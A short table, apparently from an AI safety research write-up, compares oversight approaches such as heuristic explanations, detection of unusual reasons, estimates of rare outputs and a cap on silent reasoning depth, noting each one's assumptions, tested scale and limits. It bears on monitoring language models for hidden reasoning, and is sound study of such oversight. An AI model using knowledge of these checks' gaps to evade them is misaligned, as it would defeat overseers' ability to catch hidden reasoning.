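| Heuristic explanations | Reasons for surprising behaviour | The no-coincidence principle; explanations are findable | No trained language model | Probably not |
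| Detection of unusual reasons | Outputs that come about in a new way | No exact statement exists yet | None | No |
| Estimates of rare outputs | How often a defined event occurs | Random weights; a simple input distribution | Random networks 256 units wide | Only for a named property, and untested |
| A cap on silent depth | The length of every silent chain of steps | Readable tokens; a known design | Any model whose design is known | Limits it without identifying it |
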